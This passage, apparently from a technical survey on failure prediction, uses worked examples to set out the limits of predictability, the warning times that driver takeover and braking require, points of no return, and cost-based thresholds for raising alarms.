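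Recall falls too. With this rule it equals precision at every horizon, because alarms and failures are equally common. To catch about 70 percent of failures ten steps ahead, as the rule does one step ahead, an operator has to lower the alarm threshold from 2 to about 1. The alarm then sounds 16 percent of the time, and only one alarm in ten is correct. A better predictor could not avoid this loss of accuracy, because x(t) is the complete state of the system and the forecast already uses the exact equation.

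In the example, the predictor forecasts whether x will be above 2 at a later step, even if x is already above 2. One step ahead, most correct alarms are for failures already under way. New failures are much harder to predict. If x is now just below 2, the forecast for the next step has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the chance of exceeding 2 is about 37 percent. The chance is smaller from any lower value. Even a predictor that knows the temperature exactly therefore cannot exceed about 37 percent precision on alarms for new crossings at the next step.

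### Disturbances that have not happened yet

The only cause of error in the example is noise that arrives after the prediction. In real systems, this noise could be gusts of wind, other drivers' decisions or the timing of requests to a server. *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes* (Martin, 2010) is about alarms that give the fewest false alarms for a chosen recall. It shows that forecast uncertainty grows in the same way in stable linear systems with many variables, from the uncertainty about the present state up to the system's long-run variability.

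Measurement error adds to this uncertainty, but in a stable system its effect wears off. If the present value of x is itself uncertain, with variance s², the forecast variance becomes

1 − 0.95²ᵏ (1 − s²),

a special case of a formula from Mahmood and Tran (2026), in *React or Predict?*. With s² = 0.1, the variance one step ahead is 0.19 instead of 0.10, so the imperfect sensor almost doubles it. Twenty steps ahead the variance is 0.88 instead of 0.87. In a system like this, a better sensor would noticeably improve short-range predictions and hardly change long-range ones.

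### Small errors that grow

In an unstable or chaotic system, measurement errors grow instead of fading. Two almost identical starting states move apart, at first exponentially, so an initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t. The rate λ is called the largest Lyapunov exponent. If a prediction is useful until its error reaches a tolerance Δ, solving for the time gives the usable horizon that Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, derive:

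T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of the sensor's precision, so even large improvements in precision extend it only modestly. Suppose that errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second, that a sensor locates a vehicle to within 1 centimetre, and that predictions are useful until they are off by 1 metre. The horizon is then ln(100)/0.5, or 9.2 seconds. A sensor ten times as precise adds ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 seconds. Another tenfold improvement adds another 4.6 seconds, so doubling the original horizon takes a sensor accurate to a tenth of a millimetre.

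*Certified World Models* (2026) tested the logarithmic law on a learned model of the Lorenz system, a set of three convection equations that is a standard example of chaos. In three training runs, the prediction horizon grew almost linearly with the logarithm of precision (R² between 0.975 and 0.995), and the slopes implied error growth rates within 8 percent of the known value. The law therefore held for the learned model as well as for the equations, but the test covered only one small system with no outside noise, which is a favourable case.

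The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is better understood as the time in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 than as the limit on prediction. The prediction horizon is some multiple of it that depends on the sensor and the tolerance. Some papers do treat the Lyapunov time as the limit. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. For the vehicle above, that limit would be two seconds, less than a quarter of the horizon the centimetre sensor allows.

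A controller can make a system chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three kinds of reinforcement-learning agent on simulated control tasks that had no randomness. Without control, small differences between starting states neither grew nor shrank on average. When the agents made simulated bodies stand, walk or run, the differences grew exponentially. In one walking task, tilting the torso by an extra 0.0005 degrees at the start led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps, and the total reward also varied considerably.

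*Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) points out that reducing error growth can also extend the horizon. In the vehicle example, halving the growth rate would double the horizon to 18.4 seconds, as much as a sensor a hundred times better would. Young and Pugeault penalized error growth while training the controller, which made the resulting movements less chaotic and so easier to predict without any change to the predictor.

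Whether a system will fail can be predictable even when its exact path is not. One of the agents, Dreamer V3, produced mildly chaotic movements even in easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but its rewards remained stable. It was easy to predict that the pole would stay up, even though the cart's exact position was unpredictable. In *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, Bódai (2014) likewise found no direct correspondence between how fast errors grow and how accurate alarms are in a simplified model of the atmosphere. The growth rate determines how long a predictor can follow the exact state, but an alarm only has to predict which side of a limit the system will end up on.

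### Triggers that arise late

Some failures begin with an event that can't be predicted from anything earlier, such as a child running into the road or a bit flipping in a processor. If that event happens two seconds before the failure, an alarm raised five seconds before the failure can be right only by coincidence.

This puts a cap on recall. Let q be the share of failures whose trigger arises less than the required lead time before the failure, with no earlier sign, and let a be the probability that an alarm happens to be sounding at an arbitrary moment. Then

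recall ≤ (1 − q) + qa.

In the server experiment by Cerveira and colleagues, flipped bits caused failures too quickly for any predictor to warn of them two seconds ahead, except by luck. If 40 percent of failures are triggered this late and the alarm is on 5 percent of the time, recall can't exceed 62 percent, however good the predictor is. Raising the alarm more often lifts this cap only because more of the late-triggered failures happen to follow an alarm.

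The cap on recall rises as the required lead time gets shorter, because fewer triggers arise after the prediction is due. Anyone who has recorded when each trigger arose can plot the cap against lead time before training a predictor. If a predictor's recall is already close to the cap, a better model can improve it only slightly.

In Mahmood and Tran's simulations, the amount of warning depended strongly on the system. Their sensor sent an alarm over an unreliable wireless link once it was 85 percent confident that a quantity would exceed a limit, either now or within a set number of steps. In a system like the temperature example, with 0.9 in place of 0.95, only 1.3 percent of crossings had an alarm beforehand, whether the sensor predicted one step ahead or five. In an oscillating system, the share was 35 percent with one step and 52 percent with five. An oscillation builds up visibly before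 it reaches the limit. In the simple system, the forecast always moves back towards the average, so the final rise over the limit comes from a random disturbance that the sensor can't predict. The low share in the simple system is partly due to the alarm rule. A 30 percent confidence threshold would have given warning of more crossings but raised more false alarms.

Late triggers reduce recall but don't necessarily reduce precision, because they add missed failures rather than false alarms. They can also limit precision if a predictor raises alarms when the surroundings make a trigger more likely. A camera can't show at second 12 that a child will run out at second 18, but it can show a school entrance. If a predictor raises an alarm at every school entrance, its alarms will come before many of these failures, but its precision can't exceed the chance that a child runs out.

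### Corrections by the system itself

Many dangerous situations end well because the system corrects them in time. Suppose an automated car has begun to drift and will cross the lane marking in five seconds unless its controller corrects the drift, which it has a 20 percent chance of doing each second. An alarm at the start of the drift is followed by a crossing in 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of cases, compared with 80 percent for an alarm one second before the car would cross. The car is drifting in both cases, but the earlier alarm predicts a crossing less accurately because the controller has more time to recover.

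When a system fails by drifting across a threshold, recall can stay perfect at longer lead times while precision falls, because every crossing begins with a drift but most drifts don't end in a crossing. Late triggers have the opposite effect, so reporting precision and recall separately at each lead time can help distinguish the two causes.

In Young and Pugeault's three simplest tasks, two of the agents steered the system back after a small disturbance, so trajectories with different starting points converged. A predictor that treated every deviation as the start of a failure would raise many false alarms in these tasks. A predictor that had learned how the agent responds, or could simulate the agent, would raise fewer. Corrections by a human driver are harder to foresee because the predictor can't run the driver in a simulation.

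### Why a measured curve can stay flat or rise

In a stationary Markov process, information about a failure can't increase with lead time, but it can stay constant if the cause is present long before the failure and doesn't go away. Suppose that 5 percent of cars drive all day with a dirty camera, which raises their chance of a failure in any given second from 0.1 to 2 percent. An alarm that sounds in every car with a dirty camera has a precision of 2 percent and a recall of 51 percent, both one second ahead and an hour ahead (if a failure doesn't end the drive). The alarm identifies the cars at risk but not when they will fail. Persistent conditions like this may partly explain why the accuracy of SelfOracle, a monitor that flags unusual camera images in self-driving cars, hardly falls as lead time grows.

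Sober and Steel describe a case in which information about the starting state never disappears. Without mutation, a population with two variants of a trait eventually loses one of them permanently. If chance alone decides which, a population with variant A in 60 of 100 individuals is three times as likely to end up with only A as one with it in 20 of 100, no matter how far ahead one looks. The condition that every state can lead to every other doesn't hold here, because the lost variant can't return. A failure that can't be undone, such as a robot breaking a part it needs, has the same effect on the rest of an episode.

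A predictor that observes only part of the state can even become more accurate further ahead. In Catt's example of a monthly quantity with a strong yearly pattern, the present value contains 0.14 nats of information about the next month's value, almost none about the value six months ahead, and 0.49 nats about the value a year ahead. This happens because a single monthly value isn't the whole state of the process. A predictor that remembered the past 13 months would have all the relevant history, so its information could only stay the same or decline with distance. In a stationary process, a rise in information with distance is therefore a sign that the predictor isn't using everything that could have been observed.

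Bódai found a similar result in an atmospheric model. He predicted, at various lead times, whether simulated wind speed would exceed a limit within a short interval. The predictor assigned the present state to a coarse cell and used the share of past states in that cell that had led to an exceedance. As lead time grew, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, with plateaus and brief recoveries along the way. Most of the recoveries disappeared when he chose the best cell size separately for each lead time and limit.

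Recall can also appear to rise with lead time because of how the test is built. A prediction eight seconds ahead can only be tested on failures that happen at least eight seconds into an episode. Suppose that half of all failures happen within the first five seconds and are hard to predict, while the other half develop slowly. Two seconds ahead, the predictor catches 40 percent of the quick failures and 90 percent of the slow ones, or 65 percent overall. Eight seconds ahead, only the slow failures are left in the test, and the predictor catches 80 percent of them. Its overall recall rises from 65 to 80 percent, even though its recall on the slow failures fell from 90 to 80 percent. Testing the same failures at every lead time avoids this problem.

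Precision can also rise because the base rate of failure rises, either because the prediction window is longer or because successful episodes tend to end sooner. Suppose 20 of 100 robot attempts will fail. At the beginning, an alarm on a randomly chosen attempt is right 20 percent of the time. Once 60 of the 80 successful attempts have finished, with all 20 failing ones still running, an alarm on a randomly chosen remaining attempt is right 50 percent of the time.

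### Which losses a better predictor can reduce

The log loss of any predictor splits into two parts. Suppose that, given everything the predictor observes, the true probability of a failure is 30 percent. A predictor that states exactly this has an average log loss of

−0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.61 nats.

If 30 percent of the cases that look the same to a predictor end in failure, a predictor that states 30 percent has the minimum average log loss, 0.61, and one that states 10 percent has an average loss of 0.76. The difference of 0.15 is reducible, since a better model or more training data could remove it. The other 0.61 is irreducible with these observations, because either a failure or a success can follow them. Catt emphasises that the irreducible part depends on what the predictor can observe. Another camera might separate the same cases into some with a 5 percent chance of failure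 and others with an 80 percent chance, which would lower the minimum loss.

Bódai's results show how much the observations can matter. He predicted whether the next peak in wind speed would exceed a limit, and measured the distance between the ROC curve and its ideal corner. This distance is 0 for perfect prediction and about 0.71 for guessing.

| Observations | Model without noise | Model with random noise |
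|---|---|---|
| Last peak | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Last two peaks | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Last peak and the direction of the other two variables | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Adding one more number removed nearly all of the error when there was no noise, but the same additions helped much less when there was. The error in the noiseless case had come from missing information about a fully determined system. Smoothing the noisy record lowered the best error to 0.16, so part of the error there was also reducible, but future noise made perfect prediction impossible.

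The remedy therefore depends on the cause. No predictor can foresee a disturbance that gives no sign before it happens. Better sensors can reduce errors that grow from an imprecise starting state, but the lead time gained grows only with the logarithm of the sensors' precision. A late trigger can be predicted earlier only if a new observation reveals it, such as another vehicle's report of a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. A better model can help most with the system's own corrections, if it learns how the controller responds, and with slow causes whose signs a simpler model misses in the existing data.

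A more complex model may not predict any better. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) compared two ways of forecasting unusual temperatures, a simple equation of the same type as the worked example and a physical weather model run many times. At one of the temperature thresholds tested, the two had about the same skill before the weather model's output was statistically corrected. Better forecasts may still have been possible, since each method may have missed something that the other captured.

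In principle, researchers could find out how much of the error is reducible by estimating the mutual information before they train a predictor. Catt reports that in a companion study of more than 42,000 time series, those with more measured information generally had smaller forecast errors. He recommends the method mainly for single series with at least 200 observations and no more than three past values as input. With many inputs, estimating the information can be as hard as building the predictor, so there is no simple calculation for camera images or the text of a language-model agent. Researchers in those fields have to compare predictors experimentally. If a larger model and more training data no longer improve accuracy five seconds ahead but an extra sensor does, missing information was probably the main limit. If none of these changes helps, the remaining error may be irreducible,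 or all the models tried may share the same weakness.

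## How much warning is enough to prevent a failure?

The required lead time depends on the planned response, not on the predictor. If a car brakes automatically when a crash is predicted, three seconds of warning may be enough. If a person who is reading a newspaper has to brake, the same warning may come too late.

The required lead time is the sum of several delays. The predictor has to compute its failure score and send the alarm. A person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. The system then needs time to reach safety, as a car needs time to stop after its driver brakes. An automatic response removes the human delays but not the others.

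### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that its automated system has failed to recognise. The brakes can slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 30/6 = 5 seconds and 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres.

Braking adds only 2.5 seconds to the required lead time, though, because lead time is measured back from the moment when the car would hit the lorry if nobody braked. At full speed, the car would cover the last 75 metres in 2.5 seconds. In general, braking from a speed v at a deceleration a adds v/(2a) to the required lead time.

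| Part of the response | Time |
|---|---|
| Computing and sending the alarm (assumed) | 0.3 s |
| Noticing, deciding and pressing the brake (assumed) | 2.7 s |
| Slowing down in time, v/(2a) | 2.5 s |
| Required lead time | 5.5 s |

A wet road that halves the deceleration doubles the braking time and raises the required lead time to 8 seconds. Automatic braking on a dry road lowers it to 2.8 seconds. A predictor that reliably gives four seconds of warning would therefore be early enough for the automatic brake but not for the driver.

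A late alarm can still reduce the damage. If the driver gets 4.5 seconds of warning instead of 5.5, only 45 metres remain when braking begins. The car hits the lorry at 19 metres per second, with 40 percent of its original kinetic energy.

### How quickly drivers take over

The human part of the response varies most. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time was the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

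Drivers took about 1.3 seconds longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, and about one second less when they had already been through one takeover. They also took about 1.35 seconds longer when the experiment gave them more time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to drivers responding only as fast as they see a need to, which can be slower than they are able to. When they have time, drivers check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A slow takeover in a relaxed test is therefore poor evidence that drivers need that long in an emergency.

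In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied such unhurried takeovers. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automated system until it prompted them to resume control. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for this whole range rather than the average.

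Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that the slowest responses determine the risk of a crash, and an average is a poor guide to how quickly a driver who has fallen asleep will respond. Some of the experiments also left out participants who never responded, which makes the averages too short. Results from simulators may not apply on the road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

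### From the first reaction to stable control

A takeover continues after the driver first touches the brake or the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied what happens next, using an automated car on a simulated motorway in a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation resumed.

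The analysis covers 37 drivers during the first minute after the first handover in each drive. For about the first ten seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections. The corrections then increased sharply, and the car's position in its lane became less steady. Both measures settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds.

Kuhn's *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites this experiment to support the claim that drivers who have not been paying attention can take up to 40 seconds to regain full control. But Merat and colleagues found the same delay of 35 to 40 seconds when the automation switched off at fixed intervals, so inattention alone can't explain it. The fixed intervals did help drivers keep their eyes on the road more steadily and make more steering corrections.

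The three seconds in the meta-analysis is the time drivers took to react, while the 40 seconds in the Leeds experiment is the time they took to regain stable control. A driver who only has to brake in a straight line may need little more than the time to react, but one who has to steer through roadworks between other cars may need stable control, and so a much earlier alarm. Requiring 40 seconds of warning is probably too strict for most emergencies, since no hazard prompted the Leeds handovers and a driver whose steering is still unsteady may well be able to brake. Three seconds can be too short, because drivers may react quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

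Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and recommend dividing the warning into the driver's expected takeover time and a buffer for everything after the takeover. The total warnings suggested in the experiments they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. From these experiments they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, so the buffer is more than two thirds of the warning. In one experiment that tested buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. These figures depend partly on which warnings the researchers chose to test, and many experiments compared only two or three.

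### The point of no return

The response to a warning has to take effect before the point of no return. Control engineers locate this point with backward reachability, a method that starts from the failures and works back to the states that lead to them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) distinguishes the failure set, which contains the states in which the failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which contains the states from which it has become inevitable.

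In a system that moves in steps, an engineer can build the tube by starting with the failure set and adding every state from which all available actions lead into the set at the next step. The engineer repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no new states to add or the calculation has gone back far enough. If outside disturbances matter, the engineer adds a state when, for every action, some possible disturbance would push the system into the set. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) similarly defines the tube as the states that lead to failure within a given time under some worst-case disturbance, "no matter what control actions are taken".

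For systems that move continuously, engineers calculate how close the system would come to the failure set if the controller did its best and the disturbance did its worst. The tube consists of the states where this smallest distance is zero or less. If the car in the braking example can only brake, its margin at a distance d from the lorry is

d − v²/(2a).

At 30 metres per second, the margin is 25 metres when the lorry is 100 metres away and −15 metres when it is 60 metres away. The car enters the tube when the lorry is 75 metres away, 2.5 seconds before the collision.

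The tube shrinks if the car has more options. Suppose the next lane is free and the car can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. Moving over by two metres then takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, so the point of no return moves from 2.5 seconds before the collision to 0.9. But if the planned response is to brake, the alarm still has to come early enough for braking.

If the car can only brake, every entry into the tube ends in a collision. A predictor that raises the alarm only when the car enters the tube therefore scores 100 percent on the usual measures, recall and precision, and has a lead time of 2.5 seconds, but it prevents no collisions.

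*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) calculates a different tube, the set of states from which a system can fail if it keeps following its current controller. The car that has not recognised the lorry is in this tube even 300 metres away, because its controller will not brake. A driver could still easily stop it at that distance. A useful alarm has to come while the current controller is heading for a failure and another action can still prevent it.

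Worst-case assumptions can place the point of no return too early. If the road might be wet, the calculation has to assume that the car decelerates at only 3 metres per second squared, so the tube begins 150 metres from the lorry. On a dry road, a car at 100 metres could still stop, so an alarm there would be useful even though the car is already inside the worst-case tube. The calculation also needs equations for how the system moves. No such equations exist for a language-model agent that writes software, so researchers have to measure its points of no return by experiment.

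### How the chance of prevention depends on lead time

The lead time needed to prevent a failure varies with people and conditions. Let m(L) be the probability that the response prevents the failure if the alarm comes a time L before it would occur. A fixed required lead time is the special case in which m(L) jumps from 0 to 1 at that lead time.

For the braking car, m(L) depends on how takeover times vary between drivers. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers in dense simulated traffic took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so we assume that these follow a lognormal distribution. The alarm and the braking take 2.8 seconds, so the driver stops in time if the takeover takes at most L − 2.8 seconds.

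| Lead time L | Chance of stopping in time, m(L) |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 10% |
| 6 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 76% |
| 8 s | 91% |
| 10 s | 99% |

An alarm timed for the average driver would sound 6.3 seconds before the car reached the lorry, and about 44 percent of drivers would still hit it. Another two seconds of warning would let most of those drivers avoid the lorry, but increasing the warning from 10 to 12 seconds would help almost nobody.

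The value of a predictor is then its recall weighted by m(L), less the cost of its false alarms. Let b be the share of episodes that would end in failure, r the recall, m̄ the average of m(L) over the detected failures and f the false-positive rate per episode. If a failure costs C and a false alarm costs c, the average benefit per episode is

b r m̄ C − (1 − b) f c,

leaving out the cost of responding to correct alarms. Aupy and colleagues' recall of timely predictions is r m̄ for a fixed required lead time.

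Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drives would end in a collision. One predictor catches 90 percent of these collisions 6 seconds ahead and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the other drives. A second predictor catches only 60 percent, but does so 10 seconds ahead, and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the other drives. The first prevents about 8 collisions and raises about 20 false alarms, while the second prevents about 12 and raises 98. The second therefore prevents about 4 more collisions but raises about 78 more false alarms, so it is better only if preventing one collision outweighs about 20 false alarms. Choosing an alarm threshold involves the same comparison.

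In practice, m(L) may fall again at long lead times. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the warning grows beyond the time the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who can't yet see any hazard may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review is qualitative and doesn't give the lead time where the decline begins. That point probably depends on speed, since one experiment in the review found a seven-second warning too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

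### When a robot should start again

The case is simpler when a robot can repeat a task, because failures and false alarms only waste time. In *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks* (Watson and Correll, 2023), a robot arm pressed a bearing into a tight hole, and about half of its attempts failed. A neural network predicted failures from the forces and torques at the robot's wrist. When it predicted one, the robot abandoned the attempt and started again.

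Their result gives the average total time until the first success. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, u the share that run on until they fail and a the share that the robot abandons, with average durations T_S, T_F and T_A. After a failed or abandoned attempt, the robot is back where it began, so the expected total time T satisfies

T = s T_S + u (T_F + T) + a (T_A + T).

Since s + u + a = 1, this gives

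T = (s T_S + u T_F + a T_A) / s.

Watson and Correll print a slightly different formula. It adds 1 to the numerator, and its denominator omits failures that end before the network makes a prediction, although the robot must also restart after those.

The three shares follow from the predictor's error rates. If a share p of attempts would fail without a predictor, then s = (1 − p)(1 − f), u = p(1 − r) and a = pr + (1 − p)f. Comparing T with the total time when the robot never abandons an attempt shows that restarting early saves time only if

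T_A / T_F < p(r − f) / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The left side is the average time before the robot gives up, as a share of the time a failing attempt would take. A longer lead time makes it smaller. The right side depends on accuracy and on how often attempts fail. With a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the limits are:

| Attempts that would fail | Robot must give up before this share of a failing attempt has passed |
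|---|---|
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 2% | 12% |

Suppose a success takes 30 seconds, a failure 70 and an abandoned attempt 36. If half of all attempts would fail, restarting early cuts the average total time to reach a success from 100 to 82 seconds. If only a tenth would fail, restarting early raises it from 37.8 to 39.3 seconds, because the robot then abandons more good attempts than bad ones. Restarting early also loses time if the predictor doesn't flag a failing attempt until it is nearly over.

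In the real experiment, the average total time over 120 runs fell from 101.6 seconds without the predictor to 83.4 seconds with it. The researchers' formula agreed with the measurements to within 3 percent. Total times varied widely between runs, so the exact saving is uncertain. The formula assumes that the robot can always try again. If the bearing can jam permanently, an attempt that runs too long risks a permanent jam as well as wasting time, so the case for giving up early is stronger.

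### What false alarms do to later responses

False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to the next alarm, which lowers m(L) at every lead time. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) list false alarms and low perceived reliability among the reasons earlier research gives for people not using automation. In their own interviews with 103 Tesla users, some drivers said they had stopped using the automation for a while after it braked hard without warning. These findings suggest that unnecessary interventions have a lasting effect on people's willingness to use automation, but they don't show how fast compliance falls as false alarms become more common.

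The effect could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the earlier telecommunication example, lowering the threshold raised recall from 75 to 90 percent and cut precision from 60 to 33 percent. If operators responded to 90 percent of alarms at the higher precision and 70 percent at the lower one, they would act before 67.5 percent of failures with the high threshold but only 63 percent with the low one. Replaying recorded data can't reveal this loss, because nobody was responding to the alarms when the data was recorded.

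### When prevented failures look like false alarms

If a driver brakes after an alarm and no collision follows, the record shows an alarm without a failure. Suppose 100 failures would occur without any intervention, and a predictor raises 100 alarms, 80 of them correct. Its true precision and recall are both 80 percent. If the response prevents 60 of the 80 failures, only 20 alarms are followed by a failure, so precision appears to be 20 percent. Of the 40 failures that still occur, 20 had an alarm, so recall appears to be 50 percent. A more effective response would reduce both figures further. A new predictor trained on these records would learn to treat the clearest signs of failure as harmless.

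Disengagement records can have the opposite bias, because they count cautious takeovers as failures. Kuhn explains that designers make automated cars hand back control before a situation becomes dangerous, and drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter often took over because they expected the car to fail.

The most direct remedy is to record what happens when nobody acts on the alarm. Watson and Correll trained their network on 250 attempts that the robot carried through to success or failure, which was possible because a failed attempt did no harm. In other systems where failures do little enough harm, operators can ignore a small random share of alarms and use those cases to estimate precision. Inspection can help when the alarm points to a physical defect. ByteDance's engineers, for example, could confirm alerts without waiting for each processor to fail.

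Simulators and some software systems allow a better test, because researchers can save the state at the time of the alarm and run it forward twice, once with the response and once without. If 80 of 100 saved states lead to failure without the response and 20 with it, precision is 80 percent and the response prevents three quarters of the failures. Repeating the test from states saved at different times before the failure gives an estimate of m(L), and the lead time at which the response stops helping is the point of no return for that response. If the system includes people, the accuracy of the result depends on how accurately the simulation models their behavior.

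## When should the alarm be raised?

A predictor that outputs a probability of failure still needs a rule for turning that number into an alarm. The simplest rule compares what an alarm costs with what it saves. Suppose that a failure will follow with probability p if nobody acts, and that it would cost C. Raising the alarm and responding to it costs c, and the response prevents the failure with probability m(L), which depends on the lead time L. Without an alarm, the expected cost is pC. With an alarm, it is

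c + p(1 − m(L))C,

because the response costs c in any case and the failure still happens if the response doesn't work. The alarm is therefore worth its cost if

p × m(L) × C > c, or p > c/(m(L) × C).

If a failure costs 100 and an alarm costs 5, and the response to an alarm always works, the alarm is worth raising when the probability of failure is above 5 percent. If the response works one time in five, that threshold rises to 25 percent. If it works less than one time in twenty, the alarm is not worth raising even when failure is certain.

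The threshold therefore rises as the failure approaches and the response becomes less likely to work. For the braking car in the previous section, the same costs give these thresholds:

| Time left before the collision | Chance of stopping in time | Probability that justifies an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 99% | 5.1% |
| 8 s | 91% | 5.5% |
| 7 s | 76% | 6.6% |
| 6 s | 45% | 11% |
| 5 s | 10% | 50% |

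The exact time of a failure is rarely predictable, so the rule has to weight each possible time by its probability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a collision in 5 seconds, which an alarm would prevent 10 percent of the time, and another 10 percent chance of one in 10 seconds, which it would prevent 99 percent of the time. The alarm then prevents a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 10.9 percent. This reduces the expected loss by 10.9, which is more than the loss of 5 from raising the alarm.

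False alarms often cost more than correct ones. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, study alarms in business processes and add a compensation cost for unnecessary interventions, such as losing a customer after blocking their credit card by mistake. If this cost is k, the threshold becomes

(c + k)/(m(L) × C + k).

With k = 20 and the other losses unchanged, the threshold is 21 percent if the response always works. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) uses a simpler version in which correct alarms carry no loss and always prevent the collision. If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold in that version is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

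A gentler response can justify an earlier alarm. Phoning the customer takes the bank more work than blocking the card, but causes less annoyance if the payment was genuine. If a call costs 6 instead of 5, lowers the compensation cost from 20 to 10, and is equally effective, the threshold falls from 21 to 15 percent. Blocking the card is then cheaper only when the probability of fraud is above 90 percent. In experiments by Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, choosing between two responses could beat using the better one alone, but only when the costlier response made false alarms much cheaper.

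The cost of responding can also change over time. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) describes railway repairs that always prevent a breakdown but cost exponentially more as they become more urgent. It contrasts these with unemployment benefits paid to people who have found work, where stopping the payments costs about the same at any time but the money already paid is rarely recovered. In both cases, the longer the institution waits, the more certain it has to be for an alarm to be worth raising.

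### If the probability is wrong

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20 percent of the cases given a 20 percent chance of failure should fail. If the predictor gives 7 percent when the true figure is 3 percent, the rule raises an alarm that costs 5 and saves 3 on average. An error of the same size at 40 percent would not change the decision, because the alarm would be justified either way.

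Motro and colleagues show that if the estimate is always within ε of the true probability of a collision, the extra penalty per decision is at most ε times the sum of the penalties for a missed collision and a false alarm. With penalties of 100 and 10, an error of up to 2 percentage points adds at most 2.2. They estimate the probability by simulating many possible movements of the vehicles. More simulations make the estimate more precise, but they can't correct a wrong model of how drivers behave.

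Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues avoid the need for calibration by trying many thresholds on past cases that the predictor wasn't trained on, then keeping the one with the lowest total cost. A standard calibration method they had tried did not consistently improve the probabilities. Tuning the threshold mattered most when the bad outcome cost somewhat more than the intervention. It was best never to raise an alarm when the two costs were similar, and to raise one in every case when the bad outcome cost far more. Even between these extremes, the exact threshold sometimes made no difference. For one set of loan applications, with a cost ratio of five to one, every threshold from 0 to 0.4 gave the same total cost.

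### Whether to wait for another observation

The cost rule compares an alarm now with no alarm, but a predictor can also wait and decide later. Suppose p is 10 percent and the response works 90 percent of the time. Then p exceeds the threshold of 5.6 percent, so the rule calls for an alarm, with an expected cost of 5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 6.

Now suppose that the next observation will either raise p to 40 percent, with probability 0.25, or lower it to zero. If the response will still work 80 percent of the time by then, raising the alarm when p rises costs 5 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 13. There is no cost if p falls to zero, so waiting costs 0.25 × 13 = 3.25 on average, about half as much as an immediate alarm. If the later response will work only 30 percent of the time, waiting costs 8.25 on average, so it is better to raise the alarm at once. The two options cost the same when the later response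 works about 53 percent of the time.

The general rule chooses the cheaper of the two options at each step:

V(t) = min{ c + p(t)(1 − m(t))C, E[V(t + 1)] }.

Here V(t) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, m(t) is the chance that a response at step t works, and E[V(t + 1)] is the average of V(t + 1) over the possible next observations. At the last step, the only alternative to an alarm is to accept the expected cost of the failure, pC. Working backwards from there gives the best choice in every situation. Solving this optimal stopping problem is difficult in practice because it requires the probability of every possible future observation.

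Research on early classification of time series addresses a similar problem. A classifier receives a series one measurement at a time and has to assign it to a class, such as "patient needs surgery", before the series is complete. Bondu, Achenchabe and colleagues (2022), in *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research*, define the total cost as the cost of a wrong decision plus a cost of delay that grows with time. For example, with invented numbers:

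| Decide after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
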